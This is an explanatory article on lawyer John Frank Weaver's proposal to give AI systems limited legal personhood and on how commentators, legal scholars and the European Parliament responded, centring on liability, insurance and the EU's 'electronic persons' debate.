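# Reception and criticism of John Frank Weaver's proposal for AI legal personhood

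## What did Weaver propose?

John Frank Weaver is an American lawyer who argues that legislatures should give robots and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems limited legal personhood because it would benefit human beings. A machine with this status would have a few rights and duties, far fewer than a human being has. Weaver wrote a book on how the law should adapt to robots and AI, *Robots Are People Too*, in 2013, and argued for limited personhood in the online magazine Slate in July 2014. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for advanced robots, and much of the best-known criticism of robot personhood responds to the Parliament, not to Weaver. Whether it also applies to Weaver depends on the details of his proposal.

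According to Ogilvie's *Ushering AI Into the Legal Field* (2024), Weaver practised only commercial real estate law, at the New England firm McLane Middleton, until a newspaper article on self-driving cars caught his attention. He now also chairs the firm's AI practice. His first article on the subject, *Siri Is My Client* (2012), appeared in the New Hampshire Bar Journal, and he went on to write about two dozen pieces for Slate.

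### Legal persons that are not human

A legal person is anything the law treats as a holder of rights or duties. Every human being is one, and lawyers use the term "natural person" for a human being specifically. A legal person does not need to have a mind. A company is one, since it can own property, make contracts and be a defendant in court, and so is a chartered town.

Weaver was already using this definition on his blog, *Law of Robots* (2011), before he wrote the book. There he quoted the jurist John Chipman Gray, who in 1909 defined a person as "a subject of legal rights and duties". Weaver thought this definition would let the law assign clear obligations to robots that act independently. He suggested that Google's self-driving car might become a legal person in "narrowly defined circumstances", such as when it hits a pedestrian.

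A car could be a person for one purpose and property for every other, because legal persons already hold different sets of rights. American companies can make contracts and spend money on politics but, as Weaver (2017) pointed out in *What Exactly Does It Mean to Give a Robot Citizenship?*, they cannot vote, serve on juries or hold public office. Some natural features also have person-like rights, though Yampolskiy (2018) notes in *Could an artificial intelligence be considered a person under the law?* that the legal system had to change first, for them and for corporations. A legislature can therefore decide separately, for each right or duty, whether a machine should have it.

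On his blog, Weaver also worried that one manufacturer might come to dominate the market for shop robots. Big chains could bargain with it, but a small shopkeeper would have to sign its standard contract, which would surely shift most or all of the liability (legal responsibility for harm) onto the shop. If a robot then put peanut butter into the basket of a customer with a peanut allergy, the shopkeeper would have to pay, and would have had little past data for estimating that risk. By then Weaver had also read the legal scholar Lawrence Solum, who asked in 1992 whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing money on someone else's behalf, and suggested that it carry insurance. Solum saw no reason to punish or deter an AI that managed a trust badly, but Weaver was not certain he agreed.

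Weaver's *Robots Are People Too* (Praeger, 2013) covers far more than personhood. Its three parts address whether a robot may hurt a human being, whether it must obey orders, and whether it will protect itself, questions that echo Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. According to the publisher's description, laws on liability, traffic, zoning and much else must change to protect the companies that make robots and the people who buy and use them. In its review, the summary service getAbstract describes a cumulative argument that takes up one area of life after another. The underlying premise, as Weaver later told an interviewer for lawless.tech's *AI Lawyer John Weaver*, is that almost all laws assume that "only human beings make decisions", and that machines have begun to make this assumption false.

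### The Slate article of July 2014

Weaver's Slate article opens with *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby*, in which the US Supreme Court had just recognised a company's religious freedom claim. Weaver attributes the ruling to the First Amendment, but the Court relied on a statute, the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which if anything suits an argument about the rights legislatures can grant. He then writes that Americans first treated corporations as persons to help banks, insurers, water companies and transport companies do work that people at the time saw as an essential public service. The companies needed some of the rights and responsibilities of real people to do that work.

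Weaver grants that the country has since "gone too far" with corporate personhood, but he wants to keep the original reason for it, that treating certain bodies as persons made them more useful to everybody else. He thinks the same reason covers robots, since people will soon talk to their cars, take parcels from drones and read what software writes. He therefore asks state legislatures and Congress to grant limited legal personhood to these kinds of technology. His argument does not rely on the machines' own interests, and he says the rights and duties in any such law should let robots help real people or improve their lives.

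Five rights and duties pass the test, in his view.

The first part of Weaver's proposal would let AI make contracts. If a family signs for a drone delivery of a *Curious George* collection and instead finds a disturbing film about cosmetic testing on monkeys, it needs to be able to rely on the delivery contract when it complains. Customers must be bound too, so someone who lets supermarket software plan and order the week's groceries should not be able to refuse payment on the ground that software cannot make a contract. Weaver is less clear about whom the customer contracts with. In one passage it is the grocery drone itself, because the store has hardly anything to do with the order. In another, the drone acts as the retailer's agent, and its contracts bind the company. The second arrangement would make the retailer answerable for the order, which the first is meant to avoid, and Weaver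 does not say how a court would choose between them.

The intellectual property right that Weaver proposed would credit machines for their work but give the money to human beings. US law recognised only human beings as authors and inventors, so Weaver expected anything a machine created to fall into the public domain, where anyone could use it free of charge. To encourage people to build creative machines, he wanted Congress to recognise robots and programs as authors and inventors. But because copyright and patents exist to protect the time that human beings invest, and a program might write 500 novels in a morning, he suggested a shorter term of protection, perhaps ten years, which the machine's inventor would hold.

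Guardianship of a minor is the boldest of the five. Weaver observes that a child is always in somebody's custody, which passes each day from parents to school to babysitter and back. When a parent runs errands and leaves the child with a robot nanny, the law has no good answer as to who has custody. Weaver would make the robot the guardian during that time, provided that its makers had designed, tested and vetted it well. The robot would also take on the liability, backed by its own insurance. He expects this to push manufacturers to design robots for the task and to make parents more willing to trust them. BC Law Magazine's *Should Artificial Intelligence Be a Legal Person?* (2018) reports a lecture in which he extended the idea to the care of old people.

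### Who pays when nobody is at fault

The other two items, the obligations to carry insurance and to bear liability, together contain the rule that matters most for the later dispute. Nobody could sue an owner or operator who did nothing wrong while the machine was running on its own. The victim would claim against the machine, and its insurance would pay. Weaver compares the owner to a bystander at an accident. The comparison is too generous to the owner, who chose to buy the machine and send it out, and may well profit from the trip.

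Weaver argues that people would be more willing to buy self-driving cars if they were not personally liable for the cars' accidents, and that owners and operators could work out their costs in advance. Victims might also get their money faster. He again uses the example of the drone with the wrong film. If the drone was autonomous and somehow responsible for the mix-up, the family could sue it instead of Amazon, and the compulsory insurance would cover any settlement or court order.

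The article is unclear about which owners would be protected. Weaver first limits the protection to owners who did nothing wrong, but when he discusses cars, he describes a law that "prevents plaintiffs from suing the owner". A careless owner, such as one who skipped the brake service, would be protected under the second wording but not the first. Weaver also does not discuss whether a victim could still sue the manufacturer.

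Weaver settled both points in the 2018 lawless.tech interview, using surgical robots as the example. He said the da Vinci system needs no new rules because a surgeon controls it. The surgeon is liable for their own mistakes, and the maker is liable for bad design or construction. With a truly autonomous surgical device, both would remain liable in the same way. The new category would apply only if the device acted as it should, no human made an error, and the patient was still harmed. The device would then be the liable legal person, another party would maintain its insurance, and the victim could recover no more than the value of that insurance.

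This is much narrower than "sue the robot and not the owner". It also caps a victim's compensation at the policy limit, because Weaver's five items do not include a right for the AI to own money or other property that the victim could claim. He sets no minimum amount of cover in either the article or the interview. He did see that victims might struggle to prove a case about highly technical machines. One answer he had explored borrows from workers' compensation, under which injured employees receive set payments without having to prove that the employer was at fault. A victim would show an actual injury and reasonable proof that the AI caused it. Payment would come quickly but would be lower than what a court might award.

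### Which machines, and when

Weaver's proposal concerns what he calls weak AI, meaning systems that duplicate a part of human intelligence. His examples in the 2018 lecture were self-driving cars and Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* He told lawless.tech that personhood was mainly for the more capable of these systems, such as a robot that looks after an elderly person or software that buys and sells on someone's behalf in a competitive market. Simpler systems would need it less, though it might still matter for the art and music they produce. He was "pretty confident" that robots would not legitimately seek civil rights during his career, but he expected something like an animal rights movement for robots, led by owners fond of their robots and by people who feared that rudeness to machines would spread to human beings.

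Weaver wants legislatures to act before the AI industry matures and correct their mistakes later. He supports this with two American examples. New York moved against daily fantasy sports in 2015, while the industry was young, and the two largest companies reached agreements with the state within a year. Tobacco companies, which are rich and long established, still oppose nearly every attempt to regulate them. Two examples are weak evidence, and the industries differ in more than age, but the argument explains why he was asking for guardianship laws for robot nannies in 2014.

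### Where Weaver drew the line, and where he moved it

In the 2014 article, Weaver already excludes one right. He has "a hard time seeing religious freedom" on the list, because being able to worship would not make a self-driving car drive better. This usefulness test distinguishes his robots from the company in *Hobby Lobby*.

In October 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot built by Hanson Robotics. In an article on the case, Weaver quoted the AI ethics scholar Joanna Bryson, who called the grant "obviously bullshit", and then asked what would follow if it were real. Under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Hanson would owe Sophia fair pay and Sophia could leave the country at will, though no court could enforce either right. Weaver was more troubled by the consequences for the United States. A foreign citizen can apply to become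 a US citizen, and US citizens can vote, sit on juries and stand for office. A company could build a million such robots, and a government might grant them citizenship in exchange for factories. The Thirteenth Amendment, which bans slavery, would prevent anyone from owning a robot citizen, but a robot without sentience could not run its own life, and any guardian who spoke for it might turn against the company that built it. Weaver does not mention limited legal personhood in this article, but nearly all the dangers he describes come from granting every right of citizenship at once, whereas his own proposal grants rights individually.

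Weaver was much less restrictive on free speech. In *Why Robots Deserve Free Speech Rights*, Weaver (2018) discussed Russian bots on Twitter and compared four ways of applying the First Amendment to speech that machines produce on their own. The government could treat machine speech as unprotected, but a ban would be hard to enforce across hundreds of millions of accounts and would deprive people of material they find worthwhile. Courts could treat it as the programmer's speech, but this fits badly with cases like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began making racist statements within a day, against its makers' wishes. They could protect it only when it matches the programmer's views, but many programmers are anonymous, and products like Amazon's Alexa have a great many programmers. Weaver supported the fourth option, full protection, by reading the text literally, since the amendment forbids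 laws "abridging the freedom of speech" without specifying whose speech.

His main reason was that human listeners are entitled to judge for themselves whether a speaker is "right, wrong, or badly programmed". This is similar to his 2014 reasons, but the conclusion goes further, since a bot would get every speech protection that a human has. The argument doesn't strictly need personhood, because if the interest at stake belongs to listeners, a court could protect them without changing the bot's legal status. In *Applying the First Amendment to Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Weaver acknowledged that his reading was contested and warned businesses that courts might choose a narrower one. That September, in a column titled *Everything Is Not Terminator* (2018), he backed a California bill regulating bots but asked for a better version.

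In *Everything Is Not Terminator Ai and Autonomous Weapons Under the Second Amendment*, Weaver (2022) wants courts to find the "essential principle" behind a constitutional right and then apply it to AI. He takes this approach to the right to bear arms after doing the same for speech. The literal wording of a right seems to count for less than it did in 2018. In July 2022, Slate ran an article of his under the headline "What Lawyer Would Represent an A.I. in Court? Me." Offering to represent an AI goes less far than claiming that it has rights, and it is consistent with his first article on the subject, in which Siri was the client.

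Weaver is not known to have made any statement on AI personhood from 2023 to 2026, either repeating his proposal or withdrawing it. In Ogilvie's 2024 profile, he talks about privacy, client confidentiality and software that drafts leases. His articles from these years listed on Mondaq, a legal news site, cover topics such as AI governance documents for businesses and the market for office space. Meanwhile, Idaho and Utah have passed laws declaring that AI is not a legal person, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. Weaver had asked state legislatures to do the opposite.

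## How did commentators and legal scholars respond to Weaver?

Few people responded to Weaver directly. Reviewers liked his book, and The Atlantic ran an article that was sympathetic to the proposal but quoted one sharp objection. Legal scholars were working on the same questions in those years, but at least some of those closest to his subject made little or no use of his work.

### Reviews and early coverage

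The publisher's page for Weaver (2013) quotes a review in Choice, a magazine that advises American academic libraries on what to buy. The reviewer calls the book timely and recommends it. In the quoted passage, the reviewer describes what Weaver discusses but doesn't judge whether he is right.

getAbstract gave the Praeger book an editorial rating of 8 and called it "informed and sobering". Its reviewer thought that technology enthusiasts would enjoy the jokes about famous droids, and recommended the book to entrepreneurs, investors and people in industries such as defence, shipping and home care. Those readers mainly want to know which laws might change around their business. Whether a robot should be a legal person is a different question, and the recommendation does not take it up. Both notices are evidence that Weaver had written a competent and readable survey, and neither tests the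 proposal.

The Slate article of July 2014 also reached people who build robots when the robotics website Robohub reposted part of it on 4 August as *If courts are going to treat corporations like humans* (2014). The excerpt included the passage on America's first banks and water companies.

### The car, the deer and the other car

The Atlantic published its article in 2014, and Quartz republished it. Its writer admits that legal personhood for robots sounds crazy at first, then argues that the idea is less about flesh and blood than about who or what can be taken to court. If people want robots to drive them around and bring them things, the law may have to give robots some role.

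The article uses the example of a self-driving car that Google sells to a private owner. If the car crashes, Google seems the obvious defendant because the sensors, software and control systems are its products, and people at the company had argued that traffic tickets should go to Google rather than the person in the car. But the owner could be at fault, since the car might need particular maintenance or be suitable only for certain zones.

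Weaver gave the writer a harder case, in which a self-driving car does what a good human driver would have done and swerves to avoid a deer, but hits another car. The question is whether Google should pay.

Weaver argued that the car itself should be liable, as "a separate insurable being" with its own policy, which would spare the owner frivolous lawsuits. The writer supports this by asking what company would sell 100,000 cars if it were liable for every ticket and accident. But the same article weakens that argument by suggesting that Google might accept the risk. Google could keep the cars, run them as a fleet of very safe vehicles, and take both the profits and the liability. The writer thought the car's small, light, speed-limited design suggested that Google was already preparing for something like this.

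Brian Sherwood Jones, a design consultant, disagreed with Weaver. He called it "nonsense" to say that an accident is the robot's fault, and warned that unless the law assigns liability to people there will be "mass evasion of responsibility". The writer points out that liability for an autonomous car already falls on a non-human person, the corporation. This hardly answers Jones's objection, because Google, unlike a car, has money to lose and managers who can change the next design after a large damages award.

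The article also includes Weaver's insurance argument, though not as a reply to Jones. Insurance would meet half of the objection, since an adequate policy would compensate the victim. The other half is that people who can prevent accidents need a reason to do so. How much this matters depends on the accident. In the deer case, a court applying ordinary negligence rules, under which people pay only for harm they carelessly cause, might well find nobody liable. There would then be no responsibility to evade, and Weaver's rule would give the victim an insurer to claim against.

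Jones's point about a car with worn brakes is much stronger. A reader in 2014 could fairly assume that Weaver meant to protect careless owners too, and he did not rule that out until 2018. Some of the objection still holds, because after a crash someone must establish whether the car did what a good driver would have done. The manufacturer is likely to hold most of the evidence and would have a strong incentive to present its accidents as deer cases.

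The article ends by suggesting that the law might do better to reform personhood for everything that is not human, including companies. As a counterargument, the writer cites Wendy Kaminer's warning in The Atlantic that restricting personhood to natural persons would have many unintended consequences. The writer suggests that if personhood cannot be pulled back, it may be sensible to keep extending it to robots. That seems a poor reason, because if it is so hard to take rights away from companies, legislatures should probably be slower to give them to machines.

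### What the law reviews made of him

Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, cites Weaver in a footnote, for a September 2014 Slate article rather than his personhood proposal. The article urged legislatures to pass AI laws "early and often", and Scherer cites it as an example of calls for government regulation, in a passage on public alarm about AI. He neither agrees nor disagrees with Weaver. He also remarks that legal scholars had so far met the prospect of AI regulation with "radio silence", so Weaver had few scholars to debate in 2014.

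Michalski's *How to Sue a Robot* (2018) addresses a question even closer to Weaver's but does not cite him. Many of its 244 footnotes cite newspapers and popular books, so the omission is not explained by Weaver having written for a general audience. Two articles are too few to represent the whole literature, but their engagement with Weaver is slight and does not extend to limited personhood.

Michalski's analysis is useful for judging the proposal. The law currently treats a robot as property, so anyone it injures must sue the owner. Michalski imagines a foreign company that sends autonomous trucks to the United States, one of which crashes in New Jersey and severs four of a man's fingers. If a human had been driving, New Jersey's courts could have heard the claim, because the driver chose to enter the state and use its roads. A truck cannot intend anything, so the injured man might have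 to sue abroad, and in practice he would probably not sue at all. Under Weaver's proposal, he could sue the insured truck itself close to home, but only if the law also said where a robot can be sued, which Weaver's five rights and duties do not cover.

Michalski then compares robots with existing kinds of litigant, including companies, subsidiaries, agents, children and animals, and finds that none fits. A company exists because a state has registered it, and it has rules for making decisions, whereas anyone can build a robot in a garage without telling the state. An agent agrees to act for someone else and to the limits of the job, but a robot cannot agree to anything. Weaver could answer the point about companies by proposing that owners be required to register their robots when they insure them. The point about agents is more awkward for him, because he describes the delivery drone as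 the retailer's agent in one passage of the Slate article.

The existing models also share what Michalski calls a "Faustian bargain": if the law separates a robot from its owner, the victim can sue more easily but recover less. This describes Weaver's scheme well, since it gives the victim a convenient defendant but caps the payout. Michalski would avoid the bargain by revising court procedure one rule at a time, with a new doctrine for deciding which courts have jurisdiction over a robot and separate standards for how robot and owner share liability. A successful plaintiff could seize the robot or take a percentage of its future earnings.

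Michalski also warns that his own plan could unintentionally lead to constitutional protections for robots. American corporations gained a separate status in court procedure long before they acquired such protections, and robots could follow the same path. Weaver proposed a short list of practical rights in 2014 but full protection of machine speech in 2018, which lends this concern some support.

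### Other ways to make a machine a legal person

Weaver's position is clearer when compared with those of scholars who started from different questions. Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, asked about capacities, and wrote that no program of that time had the kind that would justify a serious judicial inquiry into its personhood. He imagined two cases, an AI that applies to be a trustee and an AI that claims constitutional rights, to bring some discipline to the philosophical debate about whether machines could think.

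One side of that debate relied on John Searle's "Chinese room". In this thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rule book so well that people outside the room believe they are corresponding with someone who understands the language. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. In response to such arguments, Solum asked what practical difference the missing understanding would make, for instance to the way people conduct their affairs. Weaver is just as practical but requires less of the AI. Solum would consider an AI's status only once it could do a trustee's work, whereas Weaver would make a self-driving car a legal person because this would simplify insurance claims.

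The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that existing American law might already let software control a company with no human members. Someone sets up a limited liability company, whose owners are not personally answerable for its debts, and signs an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever a piece of software decides. The founder then withdraws, leaving the company without human members. The software never becomes a legal person, but it controls one that can own property, sign contracts and be sued. Weaver's plan would have a legislature choose which rights a machine receives, whereas Bayern's method would give software the use of nearly all of a company's rights without any legislature considering the matter. Other scholars dispute whether the law allows this.

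Scherer (2016) made the proposal most like Weaver's in *If AI Systems Can Be "Persons," What Rights Should They Have?*, an opinion piece for the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Scherer finds only one fixed rule of legal personhood, that a legal person must be able to sue and be sued. Lawmakers could decide on each of the other rights and responsibilities separately. Weaver had used the same method two years earlier, but Scherer does not mention him and mostly asks questions that Weaver had tried to answer.

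On property, for example, Scherer notes that an AI with its own assets would give victims an obvious source of compensation, but expects many people to be uncomfortable with machines that own things. Weaver avoids the difficulty by relying on insurance. On religion, Scherer wonders whether an AI that dispenses medicines could refuse to supply contraceptives, and whether its designer or its user would choose its beliefs. Weaver can settle that question quickly with his test of usefulness to human beings.

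Scherer also sees a weakness in the comparison with corporations, which much of the Slate article relies on. A corporation exists on paper and can act only through human agents, whereas an autonomous vehicle acts in the physical world without anyone telling it what to do. Even when the law treats a company as a person, the public knows that human beings are "pulling the levers", and it would not have that reassurance with an AI. This difference might be a reason to give AI systems fewer rights than companies, but Scherer concedes that it could also support giving them more, because it makes an AI more like a human being than a company is.

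The first reading matters more for Weaver, because his case never depended on robots resembling people. It does not defeat his proposal, since he meant the new status for accidents in which no human made an operating error. But Scherer's point does undermine the assumption that what worked for banks will also work for robots.

Scherer's own plan for regulation, in the law review article, does not make AI systems legal persons. A new agency would certify AI systems as safe. A person harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence, and a public fund would pay successful claimants if all the companies involved were insolvent. A person harmed by an uncertified system would not need to prove negligence and could collect the full amount from any company that had developed, sold or operated it.

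In the deer case, the other driver would get nothing under Scherer's plan if the car was certified and nobody was negligent. If the car was uncertified, the companies would pay in full. Weaver's insurance would pay in both cases, up to the policy limit. His scheme is better for the driver hit by a certified car, but Scherer's gives manufacturers a stronger reason to submit their cars for testing.

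### Proposals from 2025

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) presents a more general version of the idea of granting rights separately. It treats personhood as a bundle of obligations, meaning both rights and responsibilities, which a community can separate and assign wherever this is useful. The question then becomes which obligations suit which systems in which contexts, rather than what an AI really is. Weaver's list of five is one such bundle. However, the paper gives the word "person" a stronger meaning than he does. In its account, calling an AI a person is an "emphatic political claim" that the obligations in its bundle should take precedence over other considerations. A legislature that followed Weaver and required a car to carry insurance would not need to make that claim.

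Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, give less support to a limited status. They separate fictional persons such as companies, which the law creates and can abolish, from natural persons, whose rights rest on facts about what they are, and they hold that nothing can be both. Weaver's robots would have to be fictional persons, but on this account a fictional person is really an arrangement among human beings. When a country grants personhood to a river, the legal person is strictly an organisation with rights and duties concerning the river, because legislators can create or dissolve an organisation but not a river.

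By the same reasoning, the liable person in Weaver's scheme would be some insured entity attached to the car, and "the car is liable" would be a figure of speech. Weaver could easily accept this, since the insurer would pay either way. It would be harder to accept for the robot nanny, because the machine itself has to look after the child.

Alexander and colleagues also think the law may be able to handle today's difficult liability and copyright cases while still treating AI systems as objects. Weaver built much of his argument on such cases, so if Alexander and colleagues are right, the need for a new status was less urgent than he believed. They expect more serious trouble from future machines that people grow attached to. Owners may want to marry a companion robot, leave it an inheritance or set it free, none of which is possible while the law treats it as an object. Weaver's five rights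 and duties would not help these owners, because none covers marriage, inheritance or freedom. Alexander and colleagues' examples of the growing literature on AI personhood include Solum's essay but nothing by Weaver.

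## What became of the European Parliament's idea of electronic persons?

No robot or AI system has become a legal person under EU law. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to study the idea. The next year more than 250 people signed a letter against it. By 2020 Parliament itself had concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member who wrote the report behind the 2017 resolution, said in a Leaders League interview, *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)* (2018), that several experts had proposed the idea. She named a professor called Bertolini at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa and Alain Bensoussan, a technology lawyer in Paris, but did not credit Weaver.

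### What Parliament asked for

The European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) was a request, not a law. The Commission could refuse it but had to give reasons, according to EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017). Parliament worried that once robots made their own decisions, existing rules would not identify who had to compensate a victim.

In paragraph 59, Parliament listed six options for the Commission to examine. Under 59(a), producers or owners of certain kinds of robot would have to buy insurance, as car owners already do. Under 59(b), a compensation fund would help cover damage that insurance did not. Under 59(c), manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund or jointly took out insurance might get limited liability in return. The next two options cover administrative questions, such as whether all smart robots should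 share one fund and whether each robot should have a registration number that lets people look up the fund behind it.

Electronic persons appear only in paragraph 59(f). Parliament suggested that "in the long run" the most sophisticated autonomous robots might have this status and be "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". It added that the status might apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with other people, which could include making contracts.

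So the Commission could choose insurance and a fund without making any robot a person. Weaver had combined insurance with personhood, since in his scheme the insured machine is also the defendant. Electronic personhood and protection for manufacturers are also separate options on the list. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* described the proposal as shifting responsibility from the owner or manufacturer to the robot, and Gizmodo Australia asked whether makers and owners would be absolved. The question was fair, because 59(f) does not specify who else would remain liable. But the option that explicitly limits human liability is 59(c), which would work without electronic persons.

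Two other paragraphs restrict what 59(f) could have led to. In paragraph 52, Parliament said that a future law should not limit compensation for harm other than property damage merely because a machine caused it. This is hard to reconcile with the cap on compensation in Weaver's scheme. In paragraph 56, Parliament noted that "at least at the present stage" responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. Members voted separately on that phrase and kept it, so they deliberately left the question open.

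The proposed status also covered less than it had in the first draft. In June 2016, Fortune (2016) quoted a version in which electronic persons would have "specific rights and obligations". Germany's engineering association, the VDMA, thought the plans were too complicated and too early. The adopted paragraph no longer mentions rights, and the only duty it names is to pay for damage. As worded, it is narrower than Weaver's list of five.

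### A close vote

According to the minutes in the Official Journal of the European Union (2017), 396 members voted for the whole resolution, 123 voted against and 85 abstained. The European Parliament's online summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives the result as 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions, but in the minutes those figures are for a vote on a single word in one recital.

The vote on 59(f) was much closer. An amendment to delete it failed by 313 votes to 285, with 20 abstentions, so fifteen members changing sides would have removed electronic persons from the text. A partial breakdown on Parltrack, a website that tracks the Parliament's work, shows that those voting for deletion included 18 Polish conservatives, 12 German Greens and 17 of the 21 Italians listed from Delvaux's own Socialists and Democrats group. The German Christian Democrats split 16 to 12.

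Some opponents had spoken in the debate the day before, which the European Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki* (2017) records in the speakers' own languages. Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, told members that robots are not humans and that it was "pure science fiction to think otherwise". Delvaux had said in her opening speech that nobody proposed to treat them as humans, and a company is not human either. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal, made a better argument, that people could not be active and empowered users of robots if the law moved all responsibility onto the robots or their manufacturers. She was objecting to strict liability for manufacturers as much as to electronic persons, so her argument also counts against some of the alternatives.

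Carlos Moedas replied for the Commission without mentioning electronic persons. He pointed to existing safety laws, a consultation on liability for autonomous systems and a review of the EU's Product Liability Directive, which makes producers pay for harm from defective products. That review eventually led to new legislation.

### Delvaux's explanation

Delvaux told Leaders League in April 2018 that there was "no way a robot should be treated like a human". She said electronic personality would work "a little bit like the legal personality of companies", and could be used to raise a fund for victims if a robot was so autonomous that no one could be held liable for an accident. Weaver's scheme is a similar last resort, but uses an insurance policy instead of a fund.

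Delvaux also acknowledged a criticism from consumer associations and experts that companies no longer accountable for their products might take bigger risks. She preferred another option, which she called risk management, in which the person best placed to prevent the harm would be liable for it. According to Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019), she meant the proposal for electronic persons to start a discussion and did not present it as the best solution.

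### The open letter of 2018

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois and a member of the ethics committee of France's national research centre, started the open letter to the Commission. In 2016 she had written a study for the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee that advised against legal personality for robots. In her call for signatures, *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, she warned that the Commission's coming AI strategy could include such a status.

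The letter was a response to Parliament's resolution, not to Weaver. On 13 April 2018, Euronews (2018) reported that it had more than 150 signatories from robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics. By 8 June it had 257, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), whose author signed it.

The signatories objected on technical grounds that Parliament had overestimated even the most advanced robots. They thought its members had a superficial understanding of how robots learn and how unpredictable they are, and that science fiction and sensational press announcements had distorted their view. They therefore rejected the premise that proving who was liable for the damage would be impossible.

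Parliament had defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out without outside control. Speakers at the Utrecht seminar also pointed out that somebody has to build the robot, and that in 2018 the human involvement could still be traced. According to the blog, even the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation that runs on a few simple rules, could be described as "taking decisions".

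AI systems can do far more now than in 2018, so the charge of overestimating them is weaker. The point about tracing people has held up better, since a more capable machine still has a maker and usually an owner. But finding these people does not always settle who should pay. In Weaver's deer case, everyone knows who made the self-driving car and who owns it, but neither of them did anything wrong. This problem doesn't depend on the car having remarkable abilities.

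### Three models, and a possible fourth

The letter's legal objection is that a robot's status could not follow any of three existing models. If it followed the natural person, the robot would acquire human rights, such as rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, which would conflict with the rights of human beings. If it followed the legal entity, such as a company, the robot would need human beings to represent and direct it, and the signatories said that a robot has none. They thought the third model, the trust, was too complex, would still require a human trustee and would not solve the liability problem.

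These are good reasons not to copy any of the three models in full, but they do not show that a legislature must copy one. A robot whose only duty is to pay for damage would not also acquire a right to dignity. European law already gives companies some rights and withholds others. For example, a company cannot marry, but it can invoke the European Convention on Human Rights to protect its property.

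The objection to the company model is harder to answer, because a car cannot hire a lawyer or pay an insurance premium. A legislature could require the owner or the insurer to do these things for the car, and Weaver expected another party to maintain the insurance. But if the law has to appoint someone to act and pay for the robot, it could make that party directly liable, and it is then unclear what the robot's own status adds. This seems a more serious problem for a short list of duties than any conflict with human rights.

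Delvaux replied on the day Euronews reported the letter. According to Hansens's *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, she said the experts had read only part of her report, which asked the Commission to study a legal status and did not call for one. She was right about the wording, but the signatories were trying to influence the Commission before it decided, so they had reason to oppose even a request for a study.

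At the Utrecht seminar, Sybe de Vries questioned whether the EU had the power to make robots legal persons at all. The treaties let it harmonise national laws for the sake of the single market, but creating an entirely new civil law regime for robots on that basis would be difficult. Weaver's proposal to American state legislatures avoids this problem because states routinely decide what counts as a legal person under their own law.

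### Pagallo's distinction

In *Vital, Sophia, and Co.* (2018), Ugo Pagallo, a legal philosopher at the University of Turin, argues that scholars and policymakers confuse legal personhood with legal agenthood, the capacity to act with legal effect, for instance by concluding a contract for someone else. He would rule out full personhood for AI robots for the foreseeable future, but he wants lawmakers to consider new forms of agenthood, accountability and liability in contract and business law, especially where responsibility is spread across many people.

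Pagallo had already drawn on the Roman *peculium* in *The Laws of Robots* (2013). This was a sum of money or property that a master let a slave use for business. People who traded with the slave could claim against that fund, and the master's liability was usually limited to its value. Roman law did this without treating the slave as a person. A robot could have a similar fund, which would do much of what Weaver wanted insurance and contracts to do.

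Pagallo's rejection of full personhood does not apply to Weaver, who never asked for it. Pagallo's alternative is more of a challenge, because it suggests that at least the commercial parts of Weaver's list may not need the word "person".

### What the EU did instead

The Commission did not propose electronic persons in *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, the strategy it published on 25 April 2018. It promised guidance on the Product Liability Directive and a report on gaps in the liability rules.

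A group of legal experts set up by the Commission then concluded, in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for the purposes of liability. The group reasoned that harm from even fully autonomous systems generally comes from risks that existing people or organisations have taken, and that where it does not, new rules aimed at people would be better than a new kind of person. The experts added that an electronic person would need assets of its own to pay claims, which would in effect cap what victims could recover. Victims would then try to hold the people behind the robot liable, as they already do with companies. The experts were not discussing Weaver, but their argument about the cap also applies to his proposal, with an insurance policy in place of the assets.

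Parliament changed its position on 20 October 2020, when it adopted a resolution on civil liability for AI by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. It stated that it was not necessary to give AI systems legal personality, reasoning that harm from these systems nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

The 2020 plan kept compulsory insurance but made human beings and companies liable. The operator of a high-risk AI system would have to insure it and pay for the harm it caused, even if the operator had been careful and the system had acted autonomously. Weaver had wanted to spare the operator this liability. Parliament did agree to cap compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. The plan was also only a request to the Commission.

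In September 2022 the Commission proposed a more cautious measure, an AI Liability Directive that would not have made machines defendants. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but they could have obtained evidence about high-risk systems more easily, and in some cases courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so later that year.

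The new Product Liability Directive became law in 2024 and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if they were not careless. The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Countries could cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items under the old directive, but not under the new one.

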